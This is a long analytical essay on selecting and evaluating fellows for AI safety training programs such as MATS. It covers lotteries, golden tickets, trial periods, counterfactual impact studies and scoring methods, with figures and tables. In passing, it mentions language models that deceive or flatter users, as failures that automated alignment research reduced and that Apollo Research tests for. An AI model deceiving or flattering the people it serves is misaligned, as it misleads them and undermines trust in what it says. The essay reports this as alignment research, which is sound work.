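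A narrow lottery like the Swiss one reduces the fellows' impact by about 2 percent. A lottery among all applicants who pass a bar reduces it by more than half if 60 percent of them pass. A wide lottery is harmless only if scores carry no information above the bar, though it can help if the very top scores are fraudulent. In the earlier example with 20 inflated scores, a program with ten places would do no better than chance by taking the top ten, but it would get 2.3 times the average by drawing ten names from the top 200.

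A lottery with a sharp cutoff can also be arbitrary. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that drawing from everyone above a cutoff can reject a proposal and fund a clearly weaker one. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance of selection rise steadily with the score. In one of their examples, four candidates for two places have chances of 0, 20, 80 and 100 percent.

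If the aim is to save work, it makes more sense to draw lots before anyone reads the applications. One German funder does this. Luebber, Krach and colleagues report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that more women applied and won, and that the estimated cost of the process fell. In the model, discarding half the applicants at random and admitting the top 50 of the rest gives an average of 3.0 times. Scoring everyone and drawing 50 names from the top 100 gives the same average, but reviewers have to read 500 more applications.

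### Places for applicants whom one reviewer strongly backs

An applicant whom one reviewer loves and the others dislike can get a mediocre average score. A "golden ticket" lets a single reviewer select such an applicant. Under the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members rate each anonymous application, and everyone on the panel can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. According to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*, the White House has recommended golden tickets to American agencies, and part of the National Science Foundation is already piloting them.

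There would be plenty of candidates. Wang found that in one Swiss competition, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

Wang also used the ICLR papers to test whether a lone supporter's score adds information beyond the average score. In one test, Wang ranked papers by how far their highest score exceeded their second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. The papers selected this way ended up 7.75 percentile points below those selected by average score, and were about as good as a random draw. In another test, Wang matched 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it above the acceptance line. Those papers did no better than the ones they were paired with.

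This is evidence against reserving places based on scores alone, but nobody at ICLR had a golden ticket. A reviewer with only one might save it for a case where they know something they can't express in a score. The study also measured outcomes by average citation percentile, which counts the most important paper of the year barely more than one at the 99th percentile. Wang notes that the study therefore can't show how golden tickets perform at the extreme.

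A fellowship that matches applicants with mentors already works somewhat like this, since one enthusiastic mentor can be enough to admit an applicant. A mentor has more reason than a reviewer to choose carefully, because the mentor will spend months working with the person.

### What happened to MATS's special entrants

For summer 2026, MATS let some applicants reach its mentors without meeting the usual cutoff on its composite score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares how often mentors then put these applicants on a ranked list.

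| Group in the empirical track | Number | Ranked by a mentor | Average composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finalists | 791 | 147 (19%) | 2.46 |
| Admitted for a top coding-test score | 14 | 5 (36%) | 2.55 |
| Lowest-scoring regular entrants | 14 | 0 (0%) | 0.06 |
| Neel Nanda's trainees who cleared the bar | 9 | 5 (56%) | 2.87 |
| Neel Nanda's trainees who did not | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2.12 |
| Added because a language model matched them to a mentor's project | 118 | 13 (11%) | 2.25 |

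Mentors ranked 5 of the coding route's 14 entrants and none of the 14 marginal regular entrants, and MATS concluded that the route had added clear value. But the regular entrants are a strange benchmark, because their average composite was close to zero, far below the 1.78 of the applicants MATS rejected. Mentors ranked 19 percent of all finalists, and at that rate a group of 14 would have 5 or more ranked by chance about one time in ten.

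Nanda is a MATS mentor who runs a separate selection process. Mentors ranked 8 of the 14 trainees who had fallen below the bar, about the same rate as for those who had cleared it. The composite may have missed something that became clear over months of training. Or Nanda may have ranked familiar people, which can't be ruled out because MATS did not separate Nanda's rankings from those of other mentors. It is also unclear how far below the bar the 14 were, because MATS gives the cutoff as 0.00, which can't be right if people averaging 2.12 failed to reach it.

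A ranking also shows only that a mentor wanted to work with someone, not that the person will do well. In earlier cohorts, coding scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The special routes will have worked only if the people they admit go on to do good research.

### Short trials followed by longer support

A program can pay people to work for a few weeks and keep those who do best, rather than try to learn more from their applications. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who placed the most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Some suggested four-week trials, which could screen four to five times as many people as a normal fellowship but would produce less research.

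Suppose a trial is as informative as the original score and its errors are unrelated to those in the score. If the program tries out the top 100 applicants and keeps the best 50 on the combined evidence, the average impact of those selected rises from 3.7 to 4.4 times the pool's average. Trying out 200 raises it only to 4.8 times, and those 200 trials take 800 person-weeks, more than the 600 needed for 50 complete twelve-week fellowships.

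A trial also favors people who produce something quickly. Some of MATS's interviewees said even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A month-long trial also excludes people who can't leave a job or a degree for a place they might not get.

A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, described on the blog Nintil, offers a theoretical case for trials. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that show little promise. The blog's objection is that the model treats the set of projects as fixed, when researchers who expect an early review may never propose work that needs years to succeed.

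### Long support that tolerates failure

The best-known evidence for patience comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds American biomedical scientists for five years at a time and usually renews them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants. The institute lets its investigators change projects freely. Its first review is lenient, and how much an investigator had published predicted renewal only at the second. Investigators who are not renewed get two more years of funding to wind down their work.

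After adjusting for earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent. The hit ratio therefore rose by about 40 percent (1.97/1.39 = 1.42). The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their output pulled ahead only after four or five years.

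These estimates could be too high. Before their appointment, the investigators already averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners, and the institute's jury may have seen promise that no adjustment captures. A simpler comparison of how each group changed over time gives an increase in top papers of 44 percent. The investigators also had more money and, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil adds that the study describes the usual NIH grant as lasting three years, when fewer than 10 percent are that short.

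The study compared funding terms for two groups that similar juries had picked for their outstanding records, so the results can't show whether a program should admit riskier people. They suggest that a program may get more exceptional work from the good people it has chosen if it gives them time and freedom to fail. A fellowship could choose by strict ranking and still offer its fellows several years of support. A three-month program without follow-on funding would end long before the advantage appeared.

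A fellowship can use a trial period and still be patient if it judges fellows on the right things. Howard Hughes investigators believed that reviewers at the first review mainly wanted to see that they had started new projects with uncertain payoffs. A fellowship could likewise extend the terms of fellows who chose a good question and learned quickly from a failed experiment.

### Larger cohorts with a lower bar

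A program that can't tell which applicants are exceptional can admit more people. In the model, doubling the cohort from 50 to 100 lowers fellows' average impact, so a program that judges itself by that average would see a decline. But the extra 50 fellows still have, on average, 2.2 times the average applicant's impact, and the program admits about five of the ten applicants who will have the most impact, instead of three or four.

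American stimulus spending in 2009 let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed the usual funding cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. According to Wang, the two groups had similar citation impact per dollar. This suggests that quality did not drop sharply just below the cutoff, though it does not prove that the two groups were equally good.

The main obstacle to expanding a fellowship is supervision. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so doubling the cohort would require twice as many mentors or give each fellow about half as much mentor time. The people MATS interviewed said that organizations across the field also lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so even those with the money to hire take only people who need little help. A larger cohort could produce more trained people than these organizations can absorb.

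### Why mentors limit every rule

In reply to a proposal to randomize some admissions, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that mentors, more than fellows, are the program's main clients. Mentors volunteer their time, the best want to work only with the strongest applicants, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Kidd also thinks that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so wasting a top mentor's time could be a serious loss.

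If mentors are the scarcest resource, each should work with the person likely to benefit the world most, which favors ranking over a wide lottery. But mentors may prefer reliable applicants, even in a program meant to find outliers, because they would have to supervise a weak fellow for three months and may get little from a breakthrough that comes ten years later.

A program still controls which applicants its mentors see. For summer 2026, 804 people reached MATS's mentors. The program could fill 50 of those spots by lottery from applicants just below the cutoff, or let each mentor reconsider one rejected applicant. Mentors would spend some extra time reading applications, but none would have to accept a fellow they didn't want.

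### People suited to other work

All these rules assume the program is looking for researchers. One critic of AI safety training counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not want to do research, and argued that this shapes who works in the field. Someone at the 94th percentile in research might be at the 99th in government work or advocacy, yet would not get into the field by the usual route. An experienced hiring manager replied that a researcher can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical training rarely learns to judge technical priorities.

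MATS's interviews offer some support to both. Most technical organizations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Demand was also growing for people who manage projects across organizations or turn technical findings into policy.

A better research score would still miss most of the applicants who are best at running organizations. Suppose research talent and organizing talent have a correlation of 0.5. A program that measured research talent perfectly and admitted the top 50 of 1,000 applicants would get only about 12 of the 50 best organizers. Adding organizing ability to the same score could favor people who are fairly good at both over those who are outstanding at one. A separate track for organizers, with its own places and criteria, avoids that problem, but it needs mentors who run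 organizations.

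## Whether a fellowship changes what its best people achieve

The fourth premise of the case for exceptional fellows was that the program helps its best people achieve more. A list of distinguished alumni can't show this, because they might have achieved as much without the program.

Suppose a program has one place left and must choose between Farid and Grace. Farid would produce 10 units of useful research a year and has a 95 percent chance of entering the field even if rejected. Grace would produce 2 units a year and has a 40 percent chance of entering if rejected. Either would certainly enter after the fellowship and then work for 20 years.

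| | Farid | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Total output with the program | 200 | 40 |
| Expected output without it | 190 | 16 |
| Counterfactual effect | 10 | 24 |

Farid will be the more impressive alumnus, but admitting Grace adds more than twice as much.

That result assumes the fellowship affects only whether people enter the field. If it also made Farid and Grace 10 percent more productive, Farid's gain would rise to 30 units and Grace's to 28. In a very unequal field, a tiny improvement in the best people can outweigh a large one in everyone else. With a sigma of 1.5, a researcher at the 99th percentile produces 33 times as much as the median researcher, so making that person 3 percent more productive adds about as much as doubling the median researcher's output.

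Both gains shrink if somebody else would have done the fellow's job just as well. The program then changes who holds the job, and the field gains only what the displaced candidate does instead. Almost nobody measures this. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has come closest by reporting 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. Programs could learn more by asking employers, when they hire a fellow, what they would have done if the fellow had not applied.

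### What programs publish about their results

An evaluator audited 17 AI safety talent programs in 2026 and looked for evidence of counterfactual effects. Such programs had received at least $70 million by then.

| What a program could publish | Programs that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
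| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Without a comparison group, a high success rate may show only that a program chose its participants well. LASR Labs tells potential applicants that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. If 85 percent of the people it narrowly rejected did the same, the program made little difference to whether its participants entered the field. If only 40 percent did, it probably made a large difference.

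Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment that included its response rate, its full cost per outcome and some caveats. ML4Good had chosen its outcome measures before surveying its alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to include one for its next cohort.

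AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the 17 programs and one of the cheapest, paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), 4 of 24 survey respondents, or 17 percent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply, the conversion rate falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6 percent. The estimated cost of each additional researcher varies tenfold depending on what one assumes about those people. Arb Research settled on a conversion rate of 5 to 10 percent.

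### What MATS alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46 percent) responded. Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if no nonrespondents were, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

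Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on the online forum LessWrong. When asked whether the publication would have happened without MATS, 78 percent said that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. MATS combined the two answers, so the program's effect can only be estimated as a range. If "possibly" means a one-in-four chance that the work would not have happened, and "probably" means three in four, the program was responsible for between 20 and 59 percent of the publications. Only 8 percent said that MATS had made their publication's quality "much higher", the kind of effect that would matter most for an outstanding researcher.

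Thirty percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluator considered this possibly the most important finding, because such motivated people would probably have entered the field anyway. But it may also mean that they expected the program to offer something they couldn't find elsewhere.

The most striking answers came from founders. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without the program. Jesse Hoogland co-founded Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Hoogland thought a similar research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. If organizations like these account for most of a cohort's impact, these two answers matter more than all the percentages.

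Founders know how they met their colleagues and got their first ideas, so they have some basis for such judgments. But they can't observe what they would have done if rejected, and MATS had reason to publicize the most flattering answers. Hobbhahn has also since become a MATS mentor. According to MATS, about 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Counting the startups its rejected finalists founded would help show how much of this was due to the program.

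A program can also help people do work it did not intend to support. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), and MATS reports that two of them were helping to pretrain models at Anthropic. The survey can't show whether they would have done this work without MATS.

MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Its table puts 95 percent at AI safety organizations and 81 percent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. These job figures are hard to trust because they are possible only if MATS counted most people in both categories, and the written summary gives a lower range for safety organizations.

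The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Thirty-two people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé or a reference may mainly help a fellow win a job that someone else would have had. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, and that their views of what MATS did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

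### Speed as a goal

In reply to the audit, Kidd said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not need to be the only reason someone gets hired. That is why it picks the strongest applicants. Kidd also argued that these applicants would have gone elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time safety job. This suggests that the fellowship was their best option at the time, but they might have found a job six months later without it.

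A fellowship also has a counterfactual effect if it speeds someone up. Suppose rejection would delay both Farid and Grace by a year, and their careers would end on the same date either way. Admitting Farid would then add 19.5 units instead of 10, and admitting Grace would add 24.8 instead of 24. The extra year adds more for Farid because he produces more in a year.

The evaluator answered that speed is easy to measure, since anyone can look up how long accepted and rejected applicants took to get their first job in AI safety. So far the only evidence is alumni's own guesses about their publications. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

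### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The evaluator proposed that programs compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff (a regression discontinuity design), as the near-miss studies of grants did. A fellowship could do this with records it already has.

1. Choose an outcome, and publish the plan before anyone sees the data. The evaluator suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure.
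2. Take the scores from past rounds and look up what both accepted and rejected applicants did later. Much of this is public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Whoever records the outcomes should not know who got in. The program also needs applicants' consent or another legal basis, because they supplied their data for a different purpose.
3. Plot the outcome against the score. Fit one line to applicants a little below the cutoff and another to those a little above it.
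4. Measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If 40 percent of applicants just below it work in AI safety, and 55 percent of those just above it do, the gap is 15 percentage points.
5. Adjust for exceptions. If the chance of admission rises only from 10 to 70 percent at the cutoff, because mentors overrule some scores, then a 60-point rise in admission produced the 15-point gap. The estimated effect of the fellowship itself is 15/0.6, or 25 points.

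The adjustment would be a serious problem at MATS, where the cutoff on the composite score determines only which applicants reach the mentors. In the lowest-scoring fifth of the empirical finalists, mentors ranked about 13 percent, and about two thirds of all ranked applicants received offers. Crossing the cutoff therefore raises an applicant's chance of a place by only about 9 percentage points. Even if the fellowship made people 20 percentage points more likely to work in the field, applicants just above the cutoff would be less than 2 points more likely to do so than those just below. MATS could instead follow the 63 people in its summer 2026 round whom a mentor ranked but who received no offer.

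Small cohorts make effects hard to detect at every program. With 100 applicants on each side of the cutoff, and about half of them entering the field, the true effect would have to be roughly 40 percentage points for the design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 1,000 on each side, an effect of about 13 points would be enough. The evaluator therefore suggested pooling data from several programs, although a pooled estimate can't show which of them work. A small study that finds no significant effect is weak evidence that the program does nothing.

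Many people who miss one fellowship get into another, so a cutoff study measures what a program adds beyond the alternatives. The program's funder needs to know this, but the study would understate the value of fellowships as a whole.

The ML4Good contributor agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates usually differ very little, but objected that not every cutoff is arbitrary. ML4Good admits people who meet a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. The design can still work, since it needs only a sharp change in the chance of admission at some score.

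### The effect on the top three

A cutoff study estimates a fellowship's effect on the last people admitted. The ML4Good contributor's larger objection was that such a study would never compare one of a cohort's three best participants, who may matter most, with a similar person who was not admitted.

The evaluator replied that the program's effect may be largest at the cutoff, since the strongest applicants might succeed unaided. This is plausible if the program mainly gets people into the field, but less so for effects such as finding a co-founder or an important problem, which could matter most for someone already outstanding. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo Research, MATS had a very large effect on someone who might well have found a safety job without it.

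How much a cutoff study misses also depends on how well scores predict impact. In the selection model with a sigma of 1.5 and a validity of 0.5, someone at the cutoff has about a 4 percent chance of being in the pool's true top 1 percent, compared with 7 percent for the average fellow. When scores predict impact this weakly, many future stars score close to the cutoff. The proposed outcome is a bigger limitation, because "works full-time on AI safety" counts a star and an average researcher equally.

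Another approach is to ask people already in the field what brought them there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their most important influences. A quarter put a university group among their top four, and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. A funder could ask the same question of the 20 researchers it values most. This would cover the people a cutoff study misses, although their answers would still be opinions about what might have happened otherwise.

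### Drawing lots among finalists

Some commenters on the audit suggested randomizing admission for one round. A program would choose twice as many finalists as it has places, then admit half of them by lottery. The two groups would differ only by chance at every level of ability, so later differences would show the program's effect on strong applicants as well as marginal ones. Researchers could also compare the three most successful people in each group.

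Heavy tails would make that comparison very noisy. If impact among finalists is lognormal with a sigma of 1.5, chance alone typically changes the impact of the best person in a group of 100 by a factor of nearly two in either direction. A trial that compared averages, with 100 people in each group, could reliably detect only a program that more than doubled average impact. Detecting a 20 percent increase would take about 3,300 people in each group, or 6,600 in total, which is nearly three times as many as Żurek expected to complete all AI safety research fellowships in 2026. A trial could more easily measure how many people enter the field and how quickly.

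Kidd also objected on practical grounds, doubting that mentors would accept fellows chosen by lot and noting that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations, usually take 6 to 18 months after the program to appear. In the selection model, drawing 50 fellows by lot from the top 100 would reduce that round's impact by about a fifth.

Others thought it unfair that the best applicant in a round could lose a place by chance at a critical point in their career. A defender of the lottery replied that the ranking among finalists is mostly noise. The program could explain the lottery in advance and give a certificate to finalists who lost. It could also ask each mentor to name two applicants they would gladly supervise and toss a coin between them, so that no mentor got a fellow they didn't want.

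None of these objections applies to a study of past rounds. The evaluator argued that urgency is a reason to do such a study, because it would take nothing away from current fellows or mentors. MATS has run cohorts since the winter of 2021–22, so many of the outcomes already exist.

### If AI takes over much of the research

The value of both speed and potential depends on how long human researchers will matter. The table shows this for Farid and Grace, again assuming that rejection would delay each of them by a year.

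| Years in which their research matters | Gain from admitting Farid | Gain from admitting Grace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 4.4 |

If three years are left, a year's delay removes a third of what Farid could contribute. Kidd's case for speeding up the strongest people is therefore much better if time is short.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. MATS's summer 2027 cohort finishes in August, so its fellows might have only months before AI could do much of their work.

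AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery of users, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A newcomer with three months and a limited computing budget might well choose a similar project.

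Short timelines also weaken the case for people whose best work would come late. Suppose one applicant can produce 10 units a year immediately, while another needs four years of training and will then produce 30 a year. After 20 years the second has produced 480 units and the first 200, but the second is behind if research stops mattering in less than six years. Short timelines also lower a researcher's chance of an exceptional result. Someone who steadily writes 40 papers over 20 years, with a hit ratio of 5 percent, has an 87 percent chance of at least one hit. In the first three years they write six papers, and the chance is 26 percent.

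Estimates of a program's cost-effectiveness change too. Holton, who wrote the assessment of AI Safety Camp, compared the camp with other programs by assuming that each new researcher costs about $30,000 and contributes the equivalent of ten years of research, or $3,000 per year. If only three of those years count, the cost rises to $10,000 per year.

There are good reasons not to plan only for the short case. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, which leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that it won't. The agents at Anthropic worked on failures that people had already defined and could measure. In the test by Baig and colleagues, the best model scored well below the estimate for experienced researchers at judging safety proposals.

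If AI runs the experiments while people still choose the questions, a researcher with unusually good judgment could direct far more work than anyone can today. Researchers' impact would then become more unequal, and finding such people would be more valuable. This is consistent with what most of the technical organizations told MATS in interviews.

If a program thinks three years and 20 years are equally likely, admitting Farid adds an expected 15.3 units and admitting Grace adds 14.6, so the choice is nearly even.

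## How capping or taking logarithms changes comparisons between programs

To compare programs, evaluators have to combine each program's counterfactual effects on its fellows into one score, even if they know every effect. The simplest score is an average. Evaluators who distrust very large values may prefer to cap how much any one person can count, average the logarithms, or count the people who met some standard. When impact is very unequal, this choice can decide which program looks better.

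### Four ways to score two programs

Suppose two programs each have 20 fellows. In Program A, one fellow produces 200 units of useful research and the other 19 produce 1 unit each. In Program B, each fellow produces 5 units.

The plain mean is total impact divided by the number of fellows. For the capped mean, the evaluator first lowers every value above the cap to the cap, then takes the mean. The mean logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the fellows' impact. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, which ranks programs in the same order and is easier to read. A count above a threshold is the number of fellows whose impact reached a stated level.

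| Measure | Program A | Program B | What it assumes about value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.95 | 5 | A unit is worth the same whoever produces it |
| Mean with a cap of 100 | 5.95 | 5 | One person's units beyond 100 are worth nothing |
| Mean with a cap of 50 | 3.45 | 5 | One person's units beyond 50 are worth nothing |
| Geometric mean | 1.3 | 5 | Each doubling of a person's impact is worth the same |
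| Fellows with at least 3 units | 1 | 20 | Everyone past 3 units is worth the same, and everyone else nothing |
| Fellows with at least 100 units | 1 | 0 | Everyone past 100 units is worth the same, and everyone else nothing |

Program A produces more than twice as much research as B, yet each program leads on three of the six measures. With a cap of c, A's total is 19 + c and B's is 100, so A leads only if the cap is above 81. B leads if the cap is between 1 and 81, and the programs tie if it is 1 or less, because all the fellows then count the same.

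A logarithm discounts high output much more heavily than a cap does. A's star would have to produce 5²⁰ units, or about 95 trillion, for A's geometric mean to reach 5. Doubling the star's output from 200 to 400 raises the geometric mean no more than raising one other fellow's output from 1 to 2.

Logarithms are also undefined for zero and for negative values, such as a harmful fellow's impact. Evaluators can get around zeros by adding a constant to every value first, but the choice of constant can then determine which program ranks higher. B still has the higher mean logarithm if they add 1 to everyone's impact, but A does if they add 50.

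In the example so far, A's cohort contains exactly one star. If each of A's fellows instead has a one-in-20 chance of being a star, 36 percent of its cohorts (0.95²⁰) will contain none, and those cohorts will average 1 unit per fellow. After five cohorts, B still has a 12 percent chance of having the higher plain mean. After ten, the chance is about 3 percent.

### Two programs with the same median

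The same conflict arises when impact is lognormal. Suppose two programs have the same median impact, but sigma is 1 in one and 2 in the other. The more unequal program has a mean 4.5 times as high (e² / e^0.5), but the two programs have the same average log impact, because the average logarithm of a lognormal variable is the logarithm of its median. If the more unequal program's median were 20 percent lower, its average log impact would be lower than the other program's, even though its mean impact would be 3.6 times as high.

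A cap reduces the difference gradually. The table gives both programs' means when the median is 1 unit.

| Cap | Mean with sigma 1 | Mean with sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| 100 units | 1.65 | 5.64 |
| 10 units | 1.60 | 2.71 |
| 3 units | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 2 units | 1.11 | 1.09 |

A cap of 100 units affects only about one person in 100 in the more unequal program, but it removes nearly a quarter of that program's measured impact.

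### How 80,000 Hours' growth depended on its scale

80,000 Hours has used several scales to measure its success. It recorded a "significant plan change" when someone said its advice had led them to change their career plans in a way they thought would increase their impact. In October 2015 it began to rate each change 0.1, 1 or 10 and add up the ratings. 80,000 Hours (2016) explained that it wanted to make it harder to grow by adding many small changes.

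According to 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes*, a person whose plan change was rated 10 had typically gone to work for a highly effective organization or begun to donate more than $100,000 a year, largely because of 80,000 Hours' advice. For a rating of 1, the person had typically pledged to give to charity, and for a 0.1, they had typically made a less clearly useful move to gain skills. In 2015 the number of plan changes grew by 377 percent, but total rating points grew by only 120 percent.

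By 2017, 80,000 Hours staff thought some of the 10s deserved ratings of 100 or even 1,000. The organization's *Annual review December 2017* gives the year's results on both the old and new scales.

| Measure | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plan changes | 1,465 | 1,410 | −4% |
| Points, with 10 as the top rating | 922 | 1,205 | +31% |
| Points, with 1,000 as the top rating | about 1,200 | about 2,400 | about +100% |

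The organization therefore shrank slightly, grew by a third or doubled, depending on how much its best cases could count. Four people with ratings of 100 or 1,000 accounted for about half of the new points for 2017. Without the one person at 1,000, growth on the new scale would have been about 25 percent. 80,000 Hours had first recorded that person in 2016, so much of the growth came from raising its rating of someone it already knew about.

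The effect reversed a year later, when 80,000 Hours (2019) reported fewer points for 2018 than for 2017, mainly because it had found no new case worth 1,000 points. If the earlier case is excluded, points grew by 31 percent. Staff had put the chance of another such case at 25 to 50 percent, so a disappointing total was likely even if the organization did its work well. Capping each person at 100 points would have turned the fall into a rise of about 20 percent.

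A low maximum rating can also affect what an organization tries to do. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours listed its old maximum of 10 as a possible mistake, because it might have drawn attention away from the most valuable cases. Pursuing those cases would probably have required more original research and more personal recruitment.

Without a cap, however, the total depends on a few very uncertain judgments. 80,000 Hours also estimated each case's value in "donor dollars", the amount of extra donations that would do as much good. It valued its top case at $20 million, or 36 percent of all the value it had recorded since it began. The next nine cases made up another 27 percent. Its 80 percent range for the top case ran from $0.7 million to $60 million. Moving that estimate from the bottom of its range to the top raises the organization's total from about $37 million to $96 million.

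These comparisons also depend on costs. The 2017 review reported that value per dollar had nearly doubled during the year, and had stayed roughly flat without the top case. But it used the costs of 2017 alone as the total up to the end of 2016. The correct total in the review's cost table is $1.7 million. With that figure, value per dollar fell from about 12.5 to 9.3, because 80,000 Hours had sharply raised its estimate of what its staff could have achieved elsewhere.

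80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes a later outside check that found its top cases had been rated too highly. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a major funder, asked some of the people behind those cases more detailed questions about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's impact by a factor of two, and five cases rated 100 or more failed a stricter standard. These errors were serious, but capping ratings at 10 would understate a case truly worth 1,000 by a factor of 100.

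### Open Phil's weighted survey

An evaluator can also give some people more weight than others. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who worked on risks to the long-term future or were interested in doing so. It asked what had most increased the good they could expect to do. It invited 242 people, most of whom it or its advisers considered especially promising, and 217 responded.

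Advisers then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. One person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with weights of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger.

Weighting considerably improved OpenAI's standing, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Weighting also changed the order of the factors respondents named most often. But overall, Open Phil found only a moderate difference between weighted and unweighted results. Organizations that had helped many people had usually also helped many of those with the highest weights.

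The weights are forecasts, so they don't measure realized inequality. Advisers tended to give newcomers weights closer to the average because they knew less about them. When Open Phil tested the weights by leaving out the lowest 30 percent, the main results barely changed, but people with low weights have little effect on a weighted total. Leaving out the few people with the highest weights would have better tested how much the results depended on outliers.

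One of the survey's measures had something like a cap. Respondents rated 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" counted for 1 point, "helped" for 3 and "helped a lot" for 10, and they could give the top rating at most three times. Suppose one program helped three people a lot and another slightly helped 100 people. The first gets 30 points and the second gets 100. If a large benefit were worth 100 small ones, the first program would get 300 and rank higher.

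Before the survey, Open Phil thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times as much impact as others. The highest scorer on this measure got only about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and Open Phil moved toward the view that impact was more evenly spread. Its other measures, which did not use the point scale, also showed no gap of more than 100 times. But none of them could capture how much more one large benefit was worth than another, so the method may explain part of the apparent evenness.

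The rankings also depended on how the survey asked about influences. Open Phil itself came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. A comparison between programs can therefore change with the question format, even when everyone agrees on how to treat outliers.

### How two AI safety estimates treat outliers

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures programs in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make AI systems fail.

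By comparison, a professor's year counts as 10, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts as 0.1. The Center multiplies these values by the person's ability and the relevance of their topic, discounts them by 20 percent for each year of delay, and adjusts for the chance that the person leaves the field. It then adds up the expected years without capping them or taking logarithms.

In its simplest example, which leaves out the discount for delay, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. The expected benefit is 11.6 years (10 × 0.02 × 58). Yet 82 percent of such groups (0.98¹⁰) would produce no scientist, so an evaluator who looked at one group afterward would probably conclude that it had achieved nothing.

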